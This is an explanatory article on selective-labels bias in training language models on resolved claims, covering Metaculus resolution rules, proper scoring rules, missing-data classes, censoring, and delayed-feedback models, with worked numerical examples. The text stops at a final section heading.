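# Selective labels bias when only some empirical claims ever resolve

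## What does it mean for a claim to resolve, and what are selective labels?

In statistics and machine learning, data have selective labels when the outcome is known for only some cases, and whatever determines which cases those are may be related to the outcome. The term comes from research on courts and bail. The same problem arises when developers train a language model to make claims about the world and reward it according to which claims turn out true. A claim here is any statement that is true or false, given with a probability if the speaker is unsure. It resolves when somebody records whether it turned out true or false, and that finding becomes its label once it is attached to the claim as a training example. Many claims never get a label, and because those that do are not a random sample, a model trained on them may learn probabilities that do not hold for the rest.

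The claim that a central bank will raise its interest rate at next week's meeting will resolve within days, because the bank will publish its decision at an announced time. The claim that a drug patients start taking this year will have lowered their risk of heart failure ten years from now takes much longer. Its horizon, the time between making the claim and the date on which it can be resolved, is ten years, and even then it resolves only if someone has kept following the patients and a comparison group. The claim that a certain war began mainly because one government misread another's intentions will probably never resolve. Archives may open and historians may come to agree, but there is no date on which anyone will mark the claim true or false, and two careful readers could disagree about what "mainly" requires. A model that learns only from labels will learn a lot from interest-rate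 decisions, much less from ten-year drug effects, and nothing from the causes of wars.

### Five reasons for a missing label

People who run forecasting platforms face this problem daily because they have to close the questions they open. Metaculus, a website where several thousand people assign probabilities to future events, considers a question resolved once the outcome is known and forecasters can be scored. Its rules help show how labels go missing.

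Often a claim is unresolved because its resolution date has not come. Metaculus asks when the first humans will land successfully on Mars, and that question stays open until they do. There is nothing wrong with such a claim, but its label will come too late to train a model this year.

Other claims are too vague to resolve. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* borrow a test from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist known for measuring the accuracy of expert predictions. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" has trouble passing. The guidelines recommend replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose its top position in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. That question can resolve, but its answer doesn't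 settle whether the US has declined as a world power.

A claim can also be precise and past its resolution date but still go unlabelled because nobody pays to check it, even though money alone would be enough to get the label. Metaculus, for example, rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they judge it important enough to deserve the effort.

Some claims never resolve because their condition is never met. Metaculus lets forecasters answer questions in pairs, one for each way an earlier question might turn out. Its example is the chance of rain tomorrow if it rains today, and the chance if it does not. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the dry case and never scores it. Much policy advice has this form. For example, at most one of "unemployment will rise if the bank raises rates" and "unemployment will rise if the bank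 does not raise rates" can ever get a label.

Finally, the platform may void a question, closing it without a true or false answer. Since April 2023, Metaculus has called such a question Ambiguous if the state of the world is unclear, for example because news reports conflict or the expected data source has disappeared, and annulled if the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Neither kind gets a score. Metaculus also annuls conditional questions whose condition fails, but these are worth treating separately because their missing labels are predictable, unlike those from ordinary annulments. Anyone writing a pair of conditional questions knows in advance that one of the two will lose its label.

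These reasons differ in whether the unlabeled claim has an answer. A claim that resolves late will have one eventually, and a claim nobody checked has one already. If a claim's condition was never met, there is at most a fact about what would have happened. A vague claim may have no answer, and it makes little sense to ask whether a model's probability for it was right.

### Why train on later outcomes at all

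Claims can lose their labels in many ways, but a later outcome can settle a claim without anyone having to follow the argument for it. The usual alternative to waiting for outcomes is to have a judge, either a person or another model, grade the argument on the spot, which works as long as the judge can check what the argument rests on. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researcher Beth Barnes, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described the debaters as following one path down a tree of sub-questions until they reach something a human can check. Some paths never get there. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. Similarly, a judge today can't check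 next week's interest-rate decision, or a fact that a model has learned from data and the judge has no way to look up. The second case may be common. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) holds that an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in having learned facts about the universe that humans have not.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a model using later events as labels. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked automatically and immediately. They argue that the passage of time provides a similar check for elections and court rulings, without human annotation. The model in training sees only news published before a cutoff date. A second language model, which stays unchanged during training, reads later news and records whether the event happened. A judge model that reread the original evidence might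 only pass on its own biases, whereas later news adds new information. They also discard every example that the second model cannot resolve with high confidence, which keeps bad labels out of the training data but is also one source of selection.

### The bail case

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) starts from the decisions American judges make every day about whether to release defendants on bail before trial. To test whether an algorithm would be better than the judges at predicting which defendants will fail to return to court, one needs to know who returned. The records contain that outcome only for defendants whom a judge released. Detained defendants had no chance to abscond, and nobody will ever know what they would have done. So the judges' decisions, which the algorithm is meant to improve on, also determine which cases can be used to test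 it.

This would do little harm if judges released people by lot. They release the people they expect to return, and they may base that expectation on things that never enter the file, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom. Two defendants with identical files may therefore differ in a way that affected both the release and the outcome. (The authors' remedy, which they named contraction, makes use of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others.)

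D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the 2017 paper with coining the term and calls the problem ubiquitous. D’Amour had encountered it as a graduate student while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, there was no repayment record, so the data could show where officers were too generous but not where they were too cautious. Employers have the same problem because they never observe the job performance of candidates they turned away, as Chen, Li and Mao (2025) note in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*.

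### Notation, and how bail maps onto claims

Chen and colleagues give the problem a formal statement, and a slightly simplified version of it needs only four letters.

| | Meaning | Bail | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | what the model sees | the defendant's file | the wording of the claim and the evidence available when the model makes it |
| U | what the model does not see | the defendant's manner in court | for example, what insiders already know |
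| Y | the outcome, 1 or 0 | whether the defendant fails to return | whether the claim is true |
| R | whether a label arrives, 1 or 0 | whether the judge grants release | whether somebody records a resolution in time |

The training data contain X for every case but Y only where R = 1. The resolution probability, P(R = 1 | X), is the chance that a claim of a given kind gets a label. Labels are missing at random if, among claims with the same X, whether a label arrives is independent of the outcome, so that P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X). If this equation fails, labels are missing not at random, which Chen and colleagues describe as notoriously difficult and which typically requires information from outside the data set.

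The equation could easily fail for claims. Suppose a model gives a probability that a company's new drug will succeed in a trial, and the company announces successes at once but does not publicize failures. X is the same whether the drug succeeds or fails, the trial result is part of U, and the claim is much more likely to get a label if it is true. Metaculus warns question writers about an extreme form of this, in which a question has a clear way to resolve Yes but none to resolve No, so realistically it will either resolve Yes or be annulled.

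The closest match to a detained defendant is a conditional claim whose condition was never met. "If released, this person will return" is a conditional claim, and a judge who orders detention prevents its condition from being met. Beyond this case, the analogy is looser in two respects.

In the bail case, a decision hides the label permanently. A claim's label may be missing because of a decision (an editor rejects a question, or the staff decline to spend the 15 minutes) or because the claim hasn't resolved yet. A label missing in January may arrive in June, but developers can use it only if it arrives within a set period, the training window. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained on news questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. A claim about a drug's effect over ten years can't be included in such a data set, however carefully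 it is worded. R therefore depends on when one checks for a label, which it does not for a defendant in custody.

The other difference is who controls R. A judge or a lender influences which labels arrive, and a lender may even do so on purpose. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies a decision-maker who learns only from the cases it accepts. When all applicants look alike, the best policy is a threshold that becomes stricter as labels accumulate, and the early leniency is partly for the sake of learning. Wei's decision-maker still has no control over who applies, whereas a model that writes its own claims can also choose which claims are up for labeling. If asked about a country's prospects, it may discuss the country's decline as a world power or next quarter's GDP figure, and only the GDP claim will get a label soon. If reward comes only with labels, the model's choice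 of what to assert helps select its training data.

### From a label to a score

To turn a label into a reward, developers need a rule that converts a probability and an outcome into a number, because a forecaster who gave 70% to something that then happened was neither simply right nor simply wrong.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which claims given those probabilities turn out to be true. Of 100 claims given 70%, about 70 should be true, and if only 60 are, the forecaster is off by ten percentage points. The expected calibration error is a common summary of these gaps. Forecasts are sorted into bins by stated probability, and the gaps are averaged, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In the test set for Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules, 28.5% of the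 events happened, so a forecaster who answered "28.5%" to every question would have been perfectly calibrated on that set without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

The Brier score for a single claim is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome Y, (p − Y)². A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% always gets 0.25. Some authors reverse the sign, particularly in training, where the aim is to maximize a reward.

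Glenn Brier introduced the rule in 1950. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The modern name for this property is propriety: a scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. If the forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected score is

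q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21 and an exaggerated 90% has one of 0.25. The plain gap |p − Y| looks just as natural and is not proper: with the same belief, honesty costs 0.42 on average and a report of 100% costs only 0.30, so the rule rewards false certainty. Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, which Turtel and colleagues used as the reward in *Future-as-Label*.

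All these measures contain Y, so a claim with R = 0 gets no score and is left out of the average. Waghmare and Ziegel show that under a proper score, a forecaster who sees X minimises the expected score by reporting the probability of the outcome given X in the population being averaged. If only resolved claims enter the average, propriety only favours reporting P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1). For a question that can end only in Yes or annulment, this probability is 1, however unlikely the event is.

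## Why does training on the resolved claims give wrong answers about the rest?

In an invented example, a model has to give a probability to each of 1,000 rumours of the form "company A is in secret talks to buy company B". X is the same for every rumour, so the model cannot tell them apart, and 300 of them are true. Real talks often end in an announcement, and 60% of the true rumours resolve within the training window. When a rumour is false, there are no talks to announce, so it resolves only if the companies deny it on the record, which happens for 20% of the false rumours.

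| | True | False | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 180 | 140 | 320 | 56% |
| Unresolved | 120 | 560 | 680 | 18% |
| All rumours | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

All 320 labels are correct, but a model trained on them will learn to predict 56%. That is 26 percentage points too high for rumours in general and 39 too high for those that did not resolve. A better scoring rule would not prevent this.

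### Why a proper score leads to 56%

Leaving unresolved claims out of the average has the same effect as charging the model R(p − Y)², a Brier score that is zero whenever no label arrives. Write m for P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1), the share of true claims among the resolved ones. For a claim with a given X, the expected penalty is

E[R(p − Y)² | X] = P(R = 1 | X) × E[(p − Y)² | X, R = 1]

= P(R = 1 | X) × [(p − m)² + m(1 − m)].

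The model controls only p, and p appears only in (p − m)², so the penalty is smallest when p = m. The resolution probability scales the whole expression without moving its minimum. If another proper score replaces the square, the first line still holds, and the best report is still m by the definition of a proper score.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who defined probabilities by the bets a person would accept, used this kind of penalty deliberately. In his scheme, as Gilio and Sanfilippo (2023) describe it in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*, a person reveals their probability for A given H through a bet on A that takes effect only if H happens. If H doesn't happen, the bet is called off and the stake is returned. The matching penalty is H(A − p)², where p is the probability the person reports and A and H each count as 1 if they happen and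 0 if not. A person who wants to keep the penalty low will report P(A | H). When H is "the claim resolves", this is the penalty in the derivation above.

The score therefore works correctly, but for a question nobody meant to ask. Metaculus' conditional pairs use the device as de Finetti intended, and it is right to annul the forecast for the dry case when it rains. But when a platform annuls an ordinary question, the same arithmetic turns "Will this happen?" into "Will this happen, given that the question resolves?" Forecasters who notice the difference can use it to improve their scores. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, a 2023 paper, points out that someone whose forecasts get checked only after a catastrophe has reason to exaggerate the chance of catastrophe, since a false alarm is never checked. Training moves a model toward m without any such strategy, because each update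 lowers the model's penalty on the labels, and that penalty is lowest at m.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated how badly this can mislead anyone comparing forecasters. They drew 10,000 partly predictable outcomes from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knew everything about each outcome that could be known in advance, and the "extremist" added 2.5 to each of the perfect forecaster's predictions. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist one of 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The ranking also reversed under the logarithmic score.

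For the rumours, the contest is between a model that answers 56% and one that answers 30%, the correct probability for a rumour about which nothing more is known. These are their average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Answer | On resolved rumours | On unresolved rumours | On all rumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

On the claims that anyone can score, the right answer scores clearly worse than the wrong one. The wrong answer also looks perfectly calibrated, while the right answer looks badly calibrated because 56% of these rumours came true when it had put their probability at 30%.

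### How large the gap is

The share of true claims among the resolved ones is E[YR | X] / P(R = 1 | X): the chance that a claim is both true and resolved, divided by the chance that it resolves. Subtract the share among all claims, P(Y = 1 | X), and put both over the same denominator:

P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X) = (E[YR | X] − P(Y = 1 | X) P(R = 1 | X)) / P(R = 1 | X)

= Cov(Y, R | X) / P(R = 1 | X).

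The covariance is positive if true claims resolve more often than false ones that look the same, and negative if they resolve less often. For the rumours it is 0.18 − 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.084. Dividing by 0.32 gives 0.2625, the difference between 30% and 56.25%.

The bias arises because true and false claims resolve at different rates, not because few claims resolve. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, a study of heart disease, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) use Bayes' rule to write the odds among labelled cases as the odds in the whole population times the ratio of the labelling rate for positive cases to the rate for negative ones. If 30% of rumours are true (odds of 3 to 7) and true rumours resolve three times as often as false ones, the odds among resolved rumours are 9 to 7, or 56%. The result would be the same if only 6% of true rumours and 2% of false ones resolved.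 If 5% of each resolved, the small number of labels would make the estimate noisy, but it would be centred on 30%.

Collecting more claims in the same way does not help either. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, applies the same covariance formula to surveys and stresses that it is an exact identity, requiring no assumption about why data are missing. Meng rewrites the error of a sample average as the product of three factors: the correlation between a value and whether it gets recorded, √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of the population recorded, and the standard deviation of the values. For the rumours these are about 0.39, 1.46 and 0.46. The number of labels enters the formula only through f. A million rumours resolving at the same rates would yield 320,000 labels and the same wrong figure of 56% true, with a much narrower margin of error.

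Meng also converts such errors into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen cases that would give an equally accurate estimate. For the rumours it is about three. Investigating three rumours picked at random would estimate the share of all rumours that are true as accurately as the 320 labels do, or as 320,000 labels selected the same way would. In the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated the correlation between reporting one's vote in a large survey and voting for Donald Trump at about −0.005. Even a correlation this small makes a sample of 2.3 million voters no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Meng warns that collecting more data of this kind makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

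### Three ways for labels to be missing

The gap disappears when the covariance is zero, which depends on why the labels are missing. The usual classification of these reasons comes from Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), and the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains it using the names statisticians use today.

Labels are missing completely at random if every claim has the same chance of getting one. For example, a platform's staff might be unable to check every rumour and choose which ones to check at random. The labelled rumours would then be a small but representative sample, and about 30% of them would be true.

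Missing at random is the weaker condition defined earlier, under which the chance of a label may still vary with X. Suppose the staff check every rumour about listed companies, whose filings are public, but only one in ten about private companies, regardless of whether the rumours are true. If rumours about listed companies are more often true, the labelled rumours overall contain too high a share of true ones. The share is still right within each group, so a model given each company's listing status can learn both shares.

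Labels for the takeover rumours in the table are missing not at random, like those for the drug trials whose failures the company did not publicize. This can happen with rumours even if nobody hides anything, because an event usually leaves more of a trace than a non-event. Delay can have the same effect if true claims resolve sooner than false ones.

Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data missing. For likelihood methods, his answer was that the data must be missing at random and the parameters of the missing-data process must be distinct from those the analyst wants to learn. In the example with the listed companies, the second condition means roughly that the staff's checking rates carry no information about how often rumours are true. Training with the logarithmic score is a likelihood method, so the result covers it. A developer whose labels are missing at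 random may train on the available labels as though nothing were missing, at least if the model is flexible enough and has enough labels of every kind.

### What can still go wrong when labels are missing at random

Both of those conditions can fail. The kinds of claims that resolve often are overrepresented among resolved claims, and a model that cannot fit every kind equally well will fit those kinds better than the rest.

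Suppose that 50% of rumours about large companies are true, 40% of those about medium-sized companies and 10% of those about small ones. Within each size, true and false rumours resolve equally often, but the press follows large companies much more closely, so of 1,000 labels, 800 concern large companies, 190 medium-sized and 10 small. A crude model whose probability has to change by the same amount from large to medium as from medium to small gets its best Brier score on these labels by predicting about 50%, 38% and 26%. These predictions are within 2 percentage points for large and medium-sized companies but more than twice the right probability for small ones. With equal numbers of labels for each size, the same model would predict 53%, 33% and 13%, which are off by about 3 to 7 points. Weighting the labels can restore that balance. A large neural network is much more flexible than this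 model, but ten labels would have little effect on what it learns.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) describes the same problem in testing. If a model makes larger errors on kinds of cases that are rare in the test data but common in use, its average test score will overstate how well it performs in use, even though the relation between X and Y is the same in both settings.

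Claims of a kind that never resolves are a harder case. For them P(R = 1 | X) is zero, which makes the expected penalty zero for every p, so a model that gives such claims 5% does as well in training as one that gives them 95%. Formally, these labels count as missing at random, because R is always 0 and a constant is independent of everything. The formula for the gap becomes zero divided by zero. Statisticians therefore add a separate condition that every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. Ulichney and Coston call this condition positivity, and Chen and colleagues call it overlap.

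The 2018 paper *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* calls positivity rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the cases that every expert would turn down never appear in the labelled data. Claims about what mainly caused a war are similarly missing from the labelled data. A model will still assign them probabilities by carrying over what it learned from other claims. Some of what it carries over may be sound. For example, a model that has learned from resolved claims how unreliable a ministry's statements are could reasonably use this when judging why the ministry's government went to war. But the answer is supported only by the similarity between the two kinds of claim, and there are never any labels for the second kind with which to test that similarity.

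### Selection can reverse a ranking

The 1,000 rumours all looked alike, so selection could only shift the single probability estimated for all of them. When claims differ, and some resolve for reasons missing from the model's data, selection can also make the model rank less likely claims above more likely ones.

Schubert and colleagues found this in emergency patients with suspected heart disease. Doctors confirm that a coronary artery is blocked by threading a catheter into it, which they do only for patients they consider likely to need it. The researchers took three large neural networks pretrained on electrocardiograms (ECGs) and trained them further on catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. They measured the networks by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient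 without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The networks reached 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients. For untested patients, the researchers compared the same scores with serious cardiac events over the following 30 days, and the AUROC was only 0.381 to 0.478, meaning that patients rated as higher risk tended to be at lower risk.

A patient with an unremarkable ECG gets a catheterization only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Patients who are tested despite an unremarkable ECG therefore often have disease that the ECG does not show. A network trained only on tested patients' ECGs learns to associate unremarkable ones with disease. This association is false among untested patients, because most of those with an unremarkable ECG do not have the disease.

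Since nobody knows which untested patients had a blocked artery, the researchers had to use a different outcome for them. That change may explain some of the drop, but it can't explain all of it. Other models, trained at a hospital in Chongqing where every patient in the data had undergone the invasive test, were evaluated on the same untested patients with the same outcome. A model trained to detect a complete blockage, which tends to show on an ECG, scored 0.709, while one trained to detect unstable angina, which often does not show, scored 0.310. In a simulation with known probabilities, the scores were exactly right for tested patients, yet the AUROC among untested ones still fell to 0.38. The reversal appeared only when testing was selective and a large part of the disease was invisible to the model.

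Far-fetched rumours could raise the same problem as unremarkable ECGs. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 ordinary rumours, there are 2,000 absurd-looking ones, of which only 100 are true. Companies don't bother to deny absurd rumours, so just 1% of the false ones resolve, while half of the true ones resolve because somebody leaks the documents. That makes 50 true labels and 19 false ones. A model trained on all the labels would give absurd rumours a 72% chance of being true and ordinary ones 56%, when the right figures are 5% and 30%.

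### Why a test set does not reveal the error

Developers normally check a model by testing it on labelled data held back from training, but here the held-back claims went through the same selection as the training claims. If a developer sets aside 100 of the 320 resolved rumours, about 56 of them will be true, so a model that answers 56% will pass and the developer will have reason to discard one that answers 30%. A larger test set would only strengthen this result because, as Chen and colleagues note, the error rate measured on labelled cases converges to the error rate among labelled cases. Consumer lenders use the term "known good-bad" for training and testing only on the loans they approved. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that this approach can be highly misleading.

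No test on the same data can show whether the labels are missing at random. The record contains 180 true rumours, 140 false ones and 680 blanks. In the example, 120 of the blanks are true. If about 382 were true, the labels would be missing at random and 56% would be the right answer for every rumour, but the developer would have the same record. Ulichney and Coston note in a footnote that whether labels are missing at random is not directly testable from the observed data. Positivity is partly testable, because a developer can look for kinds of claims that have no labels.

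In medicine, some missing outcomes cannot be obtained at any price. When doctors judge that a patient will not recover after a cardiac arrest and withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) argues that testing a model on the observed outcomes is therefore not enough, and that statistical adjustments are useful for understanding the bias but do not supply the missing outcomes. Missing answers about claims are often easier to obtain. A determined investigator could find the answer to many of the 680 rumours, and auditing even a few would be informative.

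### Does a model that sees more escape the problem?

One could reply that this problem arises only because X contains too little information. The rumours looked alike, but a model that also had the companies' accounts, the history of both boards and the record of the journalist who printed the rumour would distinguish them. As X grows, fewer of the differences that could affect selection are missing from it.

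The covariance between the outcome and labelling, given X, is zero if X contains everything that affects both the outcome and whether a case gets labelled. The bail judge who noticed how a defendant behaved in court created a bias only because the file did not record that behaviour, so recording it would remove the bias. Similarly, for the kinds of heart disease that an ECG does not show, Schubert and colleagues suggest giving the model the symptoms and blood tests that the doctors had.

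The covariance is also zero if X determines Y or R. Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist lost its advantage when outcomes were highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then made only small errors even on the selected cases. A central bank announces its interest rate whether or not it raises it, so for claims about the rate, P(R = 1 | X) is close to 1 and there is hardly any selection. A model that can recognize such claims has good labels for them, but its labels for takeover rumours are no better.

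The reply fails when the outcome itself causes the label. Takeover talks, for example, cause the announcement that resolves the rumour. The developer can't add any further fact to X, like the defendant's behaviour, that would make a rumour's chance of resolving independent of its truth. More reading helps only by giving the model better evidence of whether the talks exist. As long as true rumours resolve three times as often as similar false ones, the odds it learns will be three times too high. For a rumour whose true probability is 95%, the model would give about 98%, which hardly matters. For one at 1%, it would give about 3%. That error has little effect on the Brier score, but it is serious for anyone who sets prices using the probability of rare events.

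It is also hard to know when X is rich enough. Pollsters have worked on this for decades, and one of their methods is to choose respondents who match the population on known characteristics. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied Meng's formula to such a poll from the 2024 American presidential election. Across the states, the average correlation between responding and supporting Kamala Harris was close to zero, but for Donald Trump it was well away from zero. Calculating these correlations required the true vote shares, which were known only after the election. A richer X also divides claims into finer kinds, so more kinds will have no resolved claims.

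## How does waiting time distort the labels that have arrived so far?

Some false takeover rumours never get a label, but a question with a deadline, such as "Will X happen by year T?", has an answer by year T at the latest. The answer is yes as soon as the event happens, whereas nobody can be sure of a no until the deadline has passed. Anyone who collects labels before then runs into censoring, where an outcome is unknown because observation stopped before it could occur.

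Take 1,000 questions, each asking whether some event will happen within ten years, and suppose that an event that has not happened yet has a 5% chance of happening in any given year. A developer collects the labels after two years and finds roughly this:

| | Happens by year ten | Does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved after two years | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Still pending | 303 | 599 | 902 |
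| All questions | 401 | 599 | 1,000 |

All 98 labels are correct, and all of them are yes. If the developer drops the pending questions, a model trained on the rest will learn to predict 100%. If the developer counts the pending questions as no, the model will learn to predict 10%. The right answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Waiting longer gradually brings the second method closer to this, giving 23% after five years and 37% after nine. The first method still gives 100% after nine years, because all 599 noes arrive together at the very end.

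Giving the model more information can make this worse. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 questions about similar events with a one-year deadline. After two years, all of them have resolved, 50 as yes and 950 as no. A model that ignored deadlines would answer 13% to every question, while one that used them would learn to answer 5% to the short questions, which is right, and 100% to the long ones. The second model would also pass any test on held-back labels.

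The bias favours whichever answer can arrive early, and that answer can be no. "Will this treaty still be in force in ten years?" can resolve no at any time but yes only at the deadline, so any such questions that resolve within two years will resolve no. Forecasters seem to respond to the same asymmetry. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that scoring a forecast when the event occurs gives people who prefer early rewards an incentive to overstate the chance of an early event. They find signs of this in tournament data.

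A few questions that resolve before their deadlines are enough to distort a real data set. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, first simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. Whenever the forecasts were checked before the last deadline, the probabilities appeared too low. Lehmann then examined all 2,018 events behind the yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of them had deadlines after that date (one question asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026), and all 35 had happened. Including them raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

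### What a pending question contributes

Statisticians face the same problem when they study how long patients live or machines last, and they handle it with methods called survival analysis. If a patient is alive when a study ends, the researchers do not know the date of death, but they know it will come after the study's end. Likewise, if a question is still pending after two years, we know the event did not happen in that time.

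Let h be the chance that the event happens in a year in which it is still possible. A question that resolves yes in the first year has probability h, one that resolves yes in the second has probability (1 − h)h, and one that is still pending has probability (1 − h)². If 50 questions resolved in the first year and 48 in the second, the likelihood of the whole record is

L(h) = h⁵⁰ × [(1 − h)h]⁴⁸ × [(1 − h)²]⁹⁰²,

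which is largest at

h = 98 / (1,000 + 950) = 5.0%.

The denominator counts the years in which an event could have happened. The first year contributes 1,000 and the second contributes 950, because 50 questions had already resolved. A yearly chance of 5.0% implies a 40% chance over ten years. This calculation uses every question without guessing any labels.

The same reasoning gives a probability for each pending question. An event with a 40% chance at the start has a 34% chance if it has not happened after two years, and 5% if it has not happened after nine. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, makes the general point that a delay is evidence about the outcome, and measures how informative it is. A pending case adds nothing to what the labelled ones show if the delay is unrelated to the outcome, but if being pending is enough to determine the outcome, the missing label would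 add no information.

The 40% assumes that the yearly chance stays at 5%, which nobody can check after two years. If the chance fell to 2% from the third year on, the right answer would be 23%. If it rose to 10%, the right answer would be 61%. The developer would have the same two-year record in every case. The likelihood handles pending questions correctly, but it includes no data on years three to ten.

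One way to rely less on that assumption is to ask forecasters for the probability that the event will have happened by the end of year one, year two and so on. After two years, anyone can score the first two probabilities on all 1,000 questions, including those still pending. Lehmann recommends collecting forecasts in this form. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, develop the scoring for Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, whose flood forecasts reach only seven days ahead. Proper scores for a whole distribution can stay proper when restricted to the observed period, and forecasts of a median or another quantile also have usable scores. A forecast of the average waiting time has no usable score, because the average depends on how late the late events are. The part of a forecast that lies beyond the observed period can't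 be scored until that time has passed.

### The delayed-feedback model

Online advertisers face the same problem on a shorter timescale. Some pay only when a click leads to a purchase, so the company placing the advertisement needs to estimate the probability that it will. The purchase may come a month after the click. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) point out in *Display advertising* that treating every click without a purchase so far as a failure makes the estimates too low.

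Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, turned the survival likelihood into a machine-learning method by training two models together. One estimates p, the probability that a click with given features ever leads to a purchase. The other estimates how long the purchase takes if there is going to be one, and assumes that these delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, which also depends on the features. Each click then contributes one of two terms to the likelihood:

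- purchase after d days: p × λe^(−λd)
- no purchase yet after a days: (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

The second term adds the probabilities of the two explanations for no purchase so far, which are that the person will never buy or that they will buy later. With p at 10% and an average delay of five days, a click that is one day old and has not led to a purchase still has an 8% chance of doing so, so it is weak evidence about p. After 30 days the chance is 0.03%, and the click is almost certain never to lead to a purchase. After training, the developer keeps the model of p and discards the model of delays, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains. For a claim about the future, the click corresponds to making the claim and the purchase to the event.

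If delays are exponential, then among people who will eventually buy, someone who clicked three weeks ago and still has not bought is as likely to buy in the next hour as someone who clicked a minute ago. Real buyers do not behave like this. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, note that the delays in Chapelle's own data are often periodic rather than exponential, and that their shape varies from case to case. They estimated the shape from the data and got better predictions on a real data set. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, add that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard family of distributions and change over time. The long tails matter most here, because when purchases keep arriving long after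 the model predicts they will stop, the model counts late buyers as people who will never buy, and its estimate of p is too low.

Even with the right shape, the method needs a long enough record. In the ten-year questions, 50 events happened in the first year and 48 in the second. The best fit to those counts is that every event happens eventually, at about 5% a year, which gives the correct 40% by year ten. But the split could easily have been 55 and 43 by chance. The best fit to that steeper drop is that the events that ever happen tend to happen quickly, with only 25% ever happening and 23% happening by year ten. Two years of data are too few to distinguish many slow events from a few fast ones, because both can produce the same early record.

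Advertisers can largely avoid this. Safari and colleagues used a public data set from the advertising company Criteo that covers two months of clicks and counts a purchase only if it happens within 30 days. The older clicks therefore have final labels, which show how long the slowest purchases take. A developer who started asking ten-year questions two years ago has no cases that have run the full ten years. Gaikwad's guarantees assume that the learner already has the right probability for each pending case, and Gaikwad leaves open when censored data are enough to estimate it.

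### Questions that could resolve only one way

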